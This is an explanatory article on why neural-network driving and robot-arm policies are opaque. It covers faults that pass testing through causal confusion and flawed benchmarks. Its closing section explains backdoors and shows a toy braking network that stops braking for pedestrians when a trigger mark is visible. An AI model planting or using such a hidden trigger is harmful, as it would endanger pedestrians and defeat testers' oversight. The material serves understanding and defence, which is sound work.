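# Black-box neural networks in self-driving vehicles and delivery robots: how they hide faults and tampering

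## How neural networks control robots, and why their reasons are hidden

A self-driving car, a delivery robot and a robot arm all run the same loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, software computes an action from the measurements and any instructions a person has given, brakes or motors carry out the action, and the loop repeats a fraction of a second later. Engineers call the function that computes the action the *policy*. Programmers once wrote most of it by hand as rules, but neural networks now make up more and more of it.

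A neural network is a long calculation built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. A training program sets the weights, rather than a person choosing each one by hand. It starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on a large set of examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The result is a *learned component*, a part of the robot's software whose behaviour comes from data rather than written rules.

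Makers use learned components because these can handle situations that no programmer thought to write a rule for. But nothing labels what each weight in such a component does, so a person can see everything that goes in and everything that comes out and still be unable to say why a given image led to a given action. This is called *opacity*, and an opaque component is called a "black box". How much of a robot's behaviour is opaque depends partly on how the maker has divided up the software.

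### From camera to brake

In the conventional modular design, engineers build perception, prediction, planning and control as separate programs, and each passes its output to the next. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) past a row of parked vans when a pedestrian steps out. The figures are invented, but the order of the steps is standard.

1. Perception turns the camera image into a list of objects. One entry reads: pedestrian, 18 metres ahead, 1.5 metres to the left of the car's path, walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second.
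2. Prediction extends each object into the near future. At that pace the pedestrian reaches the car's path in about 1.1 seconds.
3. The *planner*, the component that chooses the path the vehicle will follow over the next few seconds, picks a stop in lane. Braking at 5 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second takes 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres, so the car halts 8 metres short.
4. Control converts the planned path into brake commands, and keeps adjusting them as the measured speed drifts from the planned speed.

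Each module in this chain passes information to the next in ordinary units, so a person can check it against a recording of the street. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, gives bounding boxes (outlines around detected objects) and vehicle trajectories as typical examples. If the car fails to stop, an engineer can use the logs to check whether the pedestrian was detected, whether the forecast was about right, and whether the planner picked a sensible path given that forecast. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) counts this traceability as the main advantage of the modular pipeline.

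In a modular design, engineers can use the logs to find which stage failed, but the logs do not show how that stage produced its output. If perception is a neural network, the log may show that the pedestrian was missing from the object list, but not why.

This staged design also has costs, which explain why makers have been moving away from it. Errors in an early stage carry into later ones and grow, as Atakishiyev and colleagues point out. Chen and colleagues note that developers also optimise the stages for different goals: they tune a detector for mean average precision, a score for how well its boxes match labelled objects, while the planner is supposed to deliver safety and comfort. Information is also lost between stages when the format has no field for it. An object list with columns for position, speed and type cannot record that a pedestrian is looking at a phone. Dmitri Dolgov,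 co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told Understanding AI for its article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that no engineer can simply write down a set of variables sufficient for good driving. If he is right, any readable list leaves out information that good driving requires, and a maker who wants to keep that information has to let the network learn its own format.

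### What an end-to-end system leaves out

An *end-to-end system* is one network that engineers train as a whole, from sensor data to a driving path or a control command. Chen and colleagues define it as a fully differentiable program, meaning that the training software can calculate how a small change to any weight would alter the final plan. The software can therefore use a braking error to correct weights throughout the system, including those that process camera images. As early as 1988, a system called ALVINN fed a camera image and laser range readings into a small neural network that produced a steering command.

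The simplest way to train such a policy is behaviour cloning. Engineers record an expert driver as pairs of a situation *s* and the expert's action *a*, and search for the weights θ that minimise the average of

ℓ(π_θ(s), a)

where π_θ is the policy with those weights and ℓ measures the distance between the policy's action and the expert's. The formula contains a situation and two actions. It has no term for the reason. A network that brakes for pedestrians and a network that brakes for something that merely accompanies pedestrians get the same score, as long as the two things always occur together in the recordings.

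In the example of the pedestrian between the vans, a pure end-to-end system would contain neither the entry "pedestrian, 18 metres ahead" nor the forecast of 1.1 seconds. Each layer instead passes on lists of numbers, known as feature vectors or embeddings, in a format that developed during training because it lowered the error. The first result a person can read is the planned path. Some designs output steering and braking directly, without producing a path.

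A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy that takes a written instruction as well as images and outputs robot movements. It is built on a vision-language model, a network that handles pictures and text together. When conventional software for a robot arm is told to pick up the red cup, it produces a position for the cup, a choice of grip and a sequence of joint angles, and engineers can inspect each of these. A VLA goes directly from the images and instruction to the movement.

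Some VLAs also write text about what they are doing. The chip maker NVIDIA describes its driving model Alpamayo 2 Super as a combination of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 2-billion-parameter "action expert", which generates the trajectory (a parameter is roughly a weight). The model also produces reasoning traces, which are written accounts of the considerations behind a manoeuvre. In a strictly modular car, the planner has only the object list and the forecasts to go on, so the plan must be based on them. A reasoning trace, by contrast, is another output of the network, and researchers have to test whether it describes what actually caused the path.

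A maker can train a driving system end to end and still keep some readable results. Chen and colleagues stress that such a system can keep intermediate outputs, and that several of the best research systems of the time had separate modules that were trained jointly. Waymo's research model *EMMA* (2024), a single multimodal network for driving, can produce human-readable outputs such as a map of the road layout. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI, says that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, not an architecture. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone what a system records between the camera and the brake, which is what they would most want to know.

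### Which makers use which design

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, uses a design that falls between the two. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model in three parts. A sensor fusion encoder quickly combines camera, lidar and radar readings. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to generate the car's trajectory. Error signals run through the whole model during training, as in any end-to-end system.

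Waymo says the data passed between the parts of its system includes objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road layout, which people can read, and learned embeddings, which they can't. The slides in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also give "objects, sensor embeddings" as the output of sensor fusion. Engineers who know what was in a scene can use the readable data to check that the encoder found it, without running the rest of the system. But the decoder also receives the embeddings, so a correct object list in the log does not prove that the decision was based on that list.

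Tesla describes something closer to a single network. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads its AI work, wrote that the gradients, the error signals used in training, "flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs", according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. In a talk that Understanding AI quotes, he said Tesla used to prefer an explicit, modular approach because it was much easier to debug, but dropped it because human values proved too hard to write as code. His example of such a value, according to Teslarati, is whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle.

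Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups the start-up Wayve and another developer, Waabi, with Tesla. Wayve trains one foundation model (a large general-purpose network) for the entire driving task. Wayve's own diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system", but the writer at Understanding AI could find no details of how it works.

NVIDIA, which supplies other firms, plans a hybrid system. At an industry summit in September 2026, its product director Matt Cragun described a car that runs a classical stack alongside a reasoning stack based on Alpamayo. Each stack proposes a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one. This account comes from Nikkei Business's report on the E2E Autonomous Driving Summit (2026), which appeared in a sponsored section, so it is a vendor's description of its plan, not an independent finding.

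The available description of Apollo Go, the market leader in China, is older. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Is End-to-end the Endgame for Level 4 Autonomy?*, by an analyst at the consultancy IDTechEx, describes the company's software as of July 2025 as modular, with hard-coded rules. The article describes Waymo's software the same way, but Waymo's own account from December 2025 contradicts this, so the description of Apollo Go may also be unreliable. The analyst's more general guess, that even firms with an "end-to-end" label would keep some conventional algorithms for particular jobs, has held up better.

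Commercial interests influence nearly all of this debate. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures" and says the remedy is a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The company calls this layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so at least part of the check may itself be a learned component. Axios observes that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour the company with the longest record. Understanding AI suspects Tesla and Wayve of playing down the modularity of their systems because investors have paid well for the story of a radically new approach.

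Delivery robots and robot arms can use any of these designs. Elluswamy expects Tesla's driving architecture to extend to Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. Understanding AI reports that researchers have used the transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to control robot arms. An outsider cannot tell which design a particular robot uses from the way it moves, and needs the maker's documentation to find out.

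### Three kinds of opacity

These systems are hard to understand partly because companies disclose little about them, a problem separate from the use of neural networks. The writer at Understanding AI got little information from Waymo about how its model represents objects and had to infer a likely method from an earlier research paper, though Waymo's engineers presumably know the answer. *How the machine thinks*, by the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), distinguishes this kind of ignorance from two others. Burrell wrote about spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems that classify people and messages, but her distinctions also apply fairly well to robots.

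*Secrecy* is opacity that a company or state creates on purpose by withholding information, which a court order, a regulator or a change of policy can release. *Lack of expertise*, which Burrell calls technical illiteracy, means that a person has the code and logs but cannot understand them. Training or hiring a specialist solves this. The remaining kind of opacity comes from the learned function itself and the *scale* at which it operates. Even the best specialist, with full access, cannot explain why the inputs produce the outputs.

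People confuse the three in public argument. A maker may say that nobody understands the network when what's missing is a log file the maker holds. A critic may demand disclosure as though it would provide an explanation. The people involved include *safety drivers*, who sit in the vehicle, watch the system and take over when necessary, and *remote operators*, who supervise, advise or steer one or more robots over a network.

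| Person | Can usually see | Cannot see | Main kind of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the training data, every number inside the network during a run | Which of those numbers mattered, and what they stand for | Scale |
| Safety driver or remote operator | The road or a video feed, the robot's motion, whatever the display shows | How the scene led to the action, and whether the display matches what the policy used | Scale and lack of expertise |
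| Investigator | The scene, the damage, and such logs as the maker kept and released | Anything the maker did not record or will not release; after that, whatever the developer cannot see | Secrecy first, then scale |
| Bystander | The robot's movements | Everything else, including whether the robot has detected them | All three |

The developer's row sets neural networks apart. Given time, someone can trace an action by hand-written software back to a line of code and the person who wrote it, but there may be no one who can do this for a large learned component.

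### A braking network with four possible inputs

A small invented example shows how this can happen even when every number is in plain view. A robot has two detectors. The first gives p = 1 if a pedestrian is ahead and 0 if not; the second gives s = 1 if there is a dark shadow on the ground and 0 if not. Two units process these values:

h1 = max(0, p + s)
h2 = max(0, p − s)

The brake score is 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2, and the robot brakes when the score is above 0.4. Only four inputs are possible.

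| p (pedestrian) | s (shadow) | h1 | h2 | Brake score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drives on, correctly |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Brakes, correctly |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Brakes, correctly |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Brakes for a shadow |

Suppose a tester tests a robot on an empty road, with a pedestrian in flat light, and with a pedestrian who casts a shadow. The robot passes all three tests, and the tester concludes that it brakes for pedestrians. The fault appears only in a fourth test, with a shadow but no pedestrian.

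Looking inside the network helps less than one would hope, because neither unit stands for "pedestrian". h1 rises for a pedestrian, for a shadow, and most of all for both. h2 is positive for a pedestrian without a shadow but drops to zero when there is a shadow too. An engineer who looked only at h1 and labeled it the pedestrian unit would be wrong in the one case that matters. The two units together do hold the right information, because their sum is 2 whenever a pedestrian is present and never more than 1 otherwise. Raising the braking threshold from 0.4 to 0.75 would completely fix the robot.

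The algebra also explains why the shadow's influence is hard to see. With a pedestrian present, the score is 0.5·(1 + s) + 0.5·(1 − s) = 1, so *s* cancels and the shadow has no effect. Without a pedestrian, the score is 0.5·s, which depends entirely on the shadow. The shadow therefore has no single weight that applies in both situations. Engineers call a network that behaves this way non-linear, and Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attribute the difficulty of interpreting driving decisions mainly to very deep networks of this sort.

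An engineer can learn everything there is to know about this robot by filling in a table of its four inputs, but camera images have too many possible versions to fit in a table. A picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. For a single five-megapixel greyscale frame with 256 shades per pixel, the number of versions is some 12 million digits long. According to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of third-party notes on a 2025 talk by Elluswamy (so a weak source for exact figures), Tesla's driving network receives images from seven cameras at 36 frames per second over 30 seconds. Cut into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, that makes about 1.5 billion pieces of input. The notes put the total at 2 billion, and the output at two values, the next steering and the next acceleration. Testers can try only a sample of the possible inputs, and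 that sample may never include the equivalent of the shadow on the empty road.

### More features than units

In the braking network, two units carried two pieces of information, each spread over both units. Researchers call this a distributed representation. Large networks also appear to store more pieces of information than they have units, a phenomenon called *superposition*. The standard reference is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They treat a *feature*, meaning some property of the input, as a direction in the space of the units' values. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and a unit that responds to one feature will also respond to others.

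*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the point with three colours in two dimensions, and the arithmetic is short enough to do in full. Give each colour an arrow of length 1 and set the arrows 120 degrees apart:

red = (0, 1)
green = (−0.87, −0.5)
blue = (0.87, −0.5)

The second unit has the value 1 for red and −0.5 for green and for blue alike, so a reader of that unit alone cannot tell green from blue. To recover the colours one needs both units and a decoder. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the form that Elhage and colleagues used:

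x = W f
f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here *f* lists which features are present, the columns of the matrix *W* are the arrows, *x* contains the units' values, and *b* is an adjustable offset, which is zero in this example. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, as it did in the braking network. The overlap between any two arrows is −0.5.

When the input is red alone, the decoder computes 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the other colours before the bend. The bend sets the negative values to zero, so the answer is exactly right. When red and green appear together, the decoder returns 0.5 for each, which is the correct colours at half strength. When all three appear at once, the arrows cancel, *x* is zero, and the information about the input is lost. The scheme works as long as features seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms,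 explaining that when features are sparse, a non-linear decoder suppresses the interference between them but also shrinks the true values. In this example, each colour gets two thirds of a dimension.

The features of a street scene are plausibly sparse. Horses, fallen ladders and police hand signals are all useful for a driving network to detect, but they hardly ever appear in the same frame, so overlapping them is a good way to fit many rare features into a limited number of units. How far real networks do this is less certain. Elhage and colleagues found triangles like the one above, along with pentagons and tetrahedrons, in very small trained networks, but said it was very unclear what would generalise to real ones. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* adds that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction. There is still good reason to expect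 that superposition makes individual units hard to label in the networks that control robotaxis and robot arms, and researchers have built tools, such as sparse coding, to separate the overlapping features.

### Why publishing the weights is not enough

Even if makers opened their models to inspection, as is commonly proposed, faults could stay hidden. In the braking example, the reader had all seven of the network's numbers (four weights into the units, two weights out of them, and a threshold), but the fault did not show until somebody worked out the fourth row of the table.

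Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model from NVIDIA with 34 billion parameters, is a real case at the other end of the scale. At one parameter per second, a person would need more than a thousand years to look at each of them once, and would learn very little, because a single parameter has no meaning apart from the others. Because the model is open, outsiders can run it on scenes they choose, compare it with other models and probe its internal values without asking permission. This puts them in the position of the developer in the table above, who cannot read off the model's reasons either.

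The published model also may not be the one that drives the car. To fit Alpamayo into a vehicle, NVIDIA plans to distil it, which means training a smaller network to imitate the large one, and to store its weights at lower precision. The vehicle version has around 2 billion parameters, according to Nikkei Business. Waymo also distils large "teacher" models into the smaller "student" models that run on board. A student that matches its teacher's driving on the training scenes may still reach its decisions through different internal computations. Even two training runs on the same data can produce different networks, as Atakishiyev and colleagues note, citing earlier work on automotive software. An investigator who had studied the published weights would therefore still have to analyse the car's weights from the beginning.

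## How faults pass ordinary testing

The braking network that reacted to shadows passed its first three tests because none of them included a shadow without a pedestrian. If the training data has the same gap, the network learns the fault, and a test set taken from the same recordings does not reveal it.

### The light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One is trained on recordings that show the windscreen and the dashboard. The other has the same design and is trained on the same recordings with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one trained without the dashboard drives properly on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on.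 This mistake of treating something that merely accompanies an action as its cause is called *causal confusion*.

A network can score well with the wrong rule. In a hypothetical recording of 10,000 frames, ten per second, the driver brakes 20 times for three seconds each. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A network that simply copies the light starts and stops braking one frame late, so it makes two mistakes each time the driver brakes. That comes to 40 errors, or 99.6% accuracy. A network that looks for pedestrians but misjudges one frame in a hundred gets 99%, so a developer who chooses the more accurate network would choose the one that copies the light.

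In the recordings, the light depended on a driver who was watching the street. On the road no human presses the pedal, so the light depends on the network's own last action. While the light is off, the network doesn't brake, so the light stays off and the car misses all 20 occasions to brake. If something did switch the light on, the network would never release the brake. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives "latching problem" as another name for this.

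De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in standard control tasks by adding the previous action to the network's input. The tasks included three Atari games, where the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks with and without this extra input reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back from training. When they had to act, the networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input played worse even though its held-out error was lower.

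They also reprint results by Wang and colleagues, who tested two networks in a near-photorealistic driving game and gave only one of them the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The spread in the collision counts is nearly as large as the counts themselves, so that row alone would be weak evidence, but all three driving measures support the same conclusion.

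Recordings alone usually cannot show which inputs cause the expert's actions. The remedy in the 2019 paper is to intervene, by switching the light on or off by hand and seeing whether the expert's braking changes. Because *n* candidate inputs give 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, the researchers train one network that can work from any of these sets. They then try different sets in the environment, or question the expert, until they find one that works. This method assumes that somebody has already divided the input into meaningful parts such as "brake light", but a camera image arrives as pixels.

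### Why scores on recorded driving miss it

An *open-loop test* runs the system on recorded data and compares its output with what the human driver did. In a *closed-loop test*, the system's own actions change what it sees next. The brake-light network would do very well in an open-loop test, because a human driver operated the light in every frame. The review *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover.

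*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a planner can score well on the usual open-loop test without camera or lidar input. The test used nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore, and measured the distance between the planned path and the one the human drove over the next three seconds. The paper tested AD-MLP, a small network that its makers called an impractical toy. It received only 21 numbers: the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a well-known planner that uses cameras, and 1.03 for UniAD, another such planner. AD-MLP collided slightly more often than VAD (0.19% against 0.14%), but the difference amounts to two or three samples out of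 4,819.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected that AD-MLP's input included the human driver's recorded path, which might reveal the answer. They removed it, and the planning error was still 0.35 metres. They then tested VAD by replacing every camera image with a blank one. Its object-detection score fell from 45.5 to zero, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres, which showed that VAD was planning mostly from the vehicle's own speed. Planning this way works on nuScenes because 73.9% of the data is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right.

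A closed-loop test shows that the blind network, AD-MLP, drives poorly. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that AD-MLP completed no route successfully in Bench2Drive and got a driving score of 18.05 out of 100. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, each with one dangerous situation. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction.

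Some open-loop tests predict closed-loop driving better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores and found that distance from the human path barely predicted closed-loop results. Of seven methods, UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop measure, which checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress, ranked eight methods much as the simulator did (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, eight methods is a small sample, and the strongest single predictor was progress rather than collision avoidance, partly because the simulator penalises slow driving. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that on harder and more varied scenes the AD-MLP network came last in both kinds of test, but the best model differed between them.

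### When the test does some of the driving

Closed-loop tests catch the brake-light fault because the network's actions affect its later inputs. But these tests depend on software around the network, which can also hide faults. Most planners output a path, and Bench2Drive's standard controller converts it into steering. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that this controller often discards the planner's steering and aims the car at the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios, this happens in more than half of all frames. The researchers switched off this override and reran two planners on a ten-route subset.

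| System | Driving score, standard controller | Driving score, own steering only |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |
| Constant speed, no sensors, steers at the route point | 48.57 | not applicable |

UniAD's success rate fell from 30% to zero. The test covered only ten routes, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance. A car with no sensors had also come within five points of both planners. The benchmark's comfort score had a different flaw, which was that it mostly measured how long a car stood still.

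Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also say that UniAD perceives and predicts well but its planner makes little use of the results, so a correct list of objects would not explain the path it plans.

### Robot arms with scores above 90%

The standard test for vision-language-action models, LIBERO, is closed-loop. A simulated arm carries out 40 household tasks, such as putting a bottle in a basket, and a program checks whether it succeeded. But the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to see, so a policy that replays a memorised movement can score almost perfectly.

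In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three policies that had all scored above 90% on the original tasks. They changed the objects' appearance and positions, the instruction, the task and the surroundings, and ran each policy 50 times per task. With the objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0%, and the newer π0.5 scored at most 38% on any of the four groups of tasks. In the recordings, an arm told to pick up the salad dressing took a can of soup that stood in its place. When the bottle was gone, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle had been. When random letters replaced the instruction, it still fetched the salad dressing. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) moved the basket five centimetres and saw a policy drop the soup on the floor. They traced such failures to movements tied to fixed coordinates.

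*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies against seven kinds of change. It used a much larger set of scenes, with 10,030 variants according to *DIVA* (2026). The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the policies and four of the changes.

| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Objects added or moved | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
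| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 |

OpenVLA-OFT passed this robustness test for the wrong reason. It lost only 16 points in the last column because it was hardly using the instruction, so rewording did little harm. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction, it did about as well as before on the group of tasks about picking out objects. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped to nearly zero, and the policies they tested tended to carry out the original task.

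The instruction does affect OpenVLA-OFT's decisions, in ways that neither the original benchmark nor the rewording test revealed. Grant and colleagues found that without an instruction, the policy succeeded 96% of the time on the object tasks but only 12% on tasks where the scene doesn't determine the goal. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, found that competing text in the instruction cut its success rate to 0.4% of normal, while other changes of wording left it at about two thirds of normal.

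*LIBERO-MOR* is the most systematic of these benchmarks, with 22 disturbances at three strengths and 93,800 runs. Seven policies succeeded 79% to 97% of the time without disturbances, but only 40% to 63% of the time with them. Two of the policies, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, had the same 95% score on the normal tasks but differed by nearly eight points on the disturbed ones.

Developers can repair many of these faults once they know about them. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a policy whose score fell from 91.1% to 16.8% when the camera moved. Training on pairs of views of the same moment raised the score to about 87%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall, but its model scores only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with rearranged objects. All of these scores come from simulation, so they are weak evidence of how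 often a particular warehouse arm will fail. They do show that a policy can score 95% without visually locating the object.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the tests are good and the robot passes every one. Let *p* be the unknown chance of failure in one trial. If the *n* trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

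(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

A robot arm that succeeds in all 50 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 6%. With any higher failure rate, a clean run of 50 would be less than 5% likely. This bound does not mean that the arm fails 6% of the time, or that there is a 95% chance that it fails less often.

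For road deaths the same formula gives very large numbers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked them out in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then having 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse takes

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

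without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, a fleet would need about 96 deaths to count, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Evidence on lesser harms comes sooner: at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the corresponding figure is about 3.9 million miles.

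The calculation assumes that the miles are independent. A thousand cars driving around the same dry suburb log many miles but meet few new situations. They also run the same network, so if one car misreads a certain kind of trailer, all of them do. The strength of the evidence depends on how many different situations the fleet has met, and that number grows more slowly than the mileage.

It also assumes that conditions stay the same, since *p* has to be a single number throughout. A record from Phoenix bounds the failure rate there, but not in snow, in a city with trams, or on the same streets after the car's cameras change.

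### What a software update does to the record

An update changes the system that *p* describes. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, and the maker then installs a retrained network, which drives its first million miles without a death. Strictly, only those million miles are evidence about the new network. The upper bound on its death rate is therefore three per million miles, about 275 times the human rate.

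Discarding old test evidence after every change is too strict for most software. If programmers change the code that controls the indicators, they can read the code, show that it never touches the brakes, and carry over the old evidence. But retraining an end-to-end network can alter every weight in it, and nobody can tell from the weights which behaviours have stayed the same. An engineer who could show that an update at most doubles the risk in any situation could keep the old record and double the bound from 3/n to 6/n, but that factor of two is hard to justify.

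The camera experiments include a small example of an update that goes wrong. Before arriving at the paired-view method, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* tried the obvious repair of training on demonstrations from many camera positions. This raised the success rate with a moved camera from 16.8% to 74.7%, but lowered it with the camera in its normal place from 91.1% to 78.7%. The developers saw the loss because they reran the old test, but they would not have noticed a loss in a situation the test didn't cover.

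In 2026, Waymo reported a cumulative total of more than 200 million driverless miles, driven by many versions of its software. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires a distance in the same range from a single version that never changes.

### Can simulation replace the miles?

Developers object, reasonably, that nobody tests cars this way. Most miles are uneventful, so it makes more sense to go straight to the dangerous moments, in a simulator or on a closed track. One can write the risk of death per mile as

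r = λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + … + r₀

where each λ is how often a listed scenario comes up per mile, each *q* is the chance that the car causes a death when it does, and r₀ is the risk from everything not on the list.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked vans once every 100,000 miles (again an invented figure). A simulator runs 10,000 versions of the scene overnight, and the car handles all of them. By the 3/n rule, *q* is at most 3 in 10,000, so the scenario contributes at most 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles. On the road, that many encounters would have taken a billion miles. For the scenarios on the list, simulation therefore avoids much of the road testing that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. The maker can also rerun the same 10,000 scenes after each update to the network.

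The result holds only if the simulated encounters resemble real ones in the features the network responds to, and the developer of an opaque network doesn't know what those features are. The robot that brakes for shadows would pass every scene in a simulator that draws no shadows. As Bench2Drive's controller shows, an error in the test software can also inflate one planner's score without affecting another's. The frequencies λ have to come from real roads.

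Simulated runs of listed scenarios do not reduce r₀. Search programs help somewhat, since they can automatically vary speeds, angles and lighting and find bad combinations that no person would have listed, but they vary only what somebody built into the simulator. Tests of OpenVLA-OFT illustrate how much a list can leave out. The model scored 97% on the original benchmark, but it did far worse when one team moved the camera and almost never succeeded when another added competing text to the instruction. Both weaknesses existed before anyone had a test for them. Faults in handling obvious hazards can also pass testing, as when Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses.

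Makers can shrink r₀ by turning each near miss on the road into a new scenario. They then retrain the network to handle it, and the mile count for the new version starts from zero.

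## How deliberate tampering can stay hidden in a robot's network

The faults in the last section were accidents caused by gaps in the recordings, but someone with access to the training can also add a fault on purpose. A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a network that appears only when a chosen signal, the *trigger*, is present. The trigger can be an object in view, a phrase in the instruction, or both. Without the trigger, the robot works as it should, and a tester who doesn't know what the trigger is has no particular reason to try it.

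### Backdoors, misleading objects and intrusions

Two other kinds of attack can cause the same accident. In one, the attacker computes a pattern that exploits a weakness in a network nobody has tampered with, prints the pattern and places it where the camera will see it. The maker can run the same search, find the weakness and retrain the network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, point out that anyone may find and use such a natural weakness, whereas the backdoors they study work only for people who hold a secret key.

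An intruder can also break into the robot's computer and send commands straight to the motors, or replace the software. These attacks work just as well on a robot that runs on hand-written rules, and the usual computer security defences apply. For example, the robot can compute a short fingerprint of its weights file at every start and compare it with that of the released version. If an intruder has changed even one weight, the two won't match. But this check can't detect a backdoor that was already in the file when the maker took the fingerprint.

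The backdoor is the only one of these attacks that depends on engineers being unable to read the network. If they could see a rule like "ignore pedestrians when this mark is in view" in the weights, they would find the backdoor before delivery.

### How a network learns a hidden condition

The braking network from the first section can be given a backdoor with one extra number. With its threshold raised to 0.75, the robot brakes for pedestrians and ignores shadows. Now add a third detector, which gives t = 1 if a certain mark is in view and 0 if not, and subtract it from the score:

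brake score = 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 − t

| | Mark absent (t = 0) | Mark present (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Score 1, brakes | Score 0, drives on |
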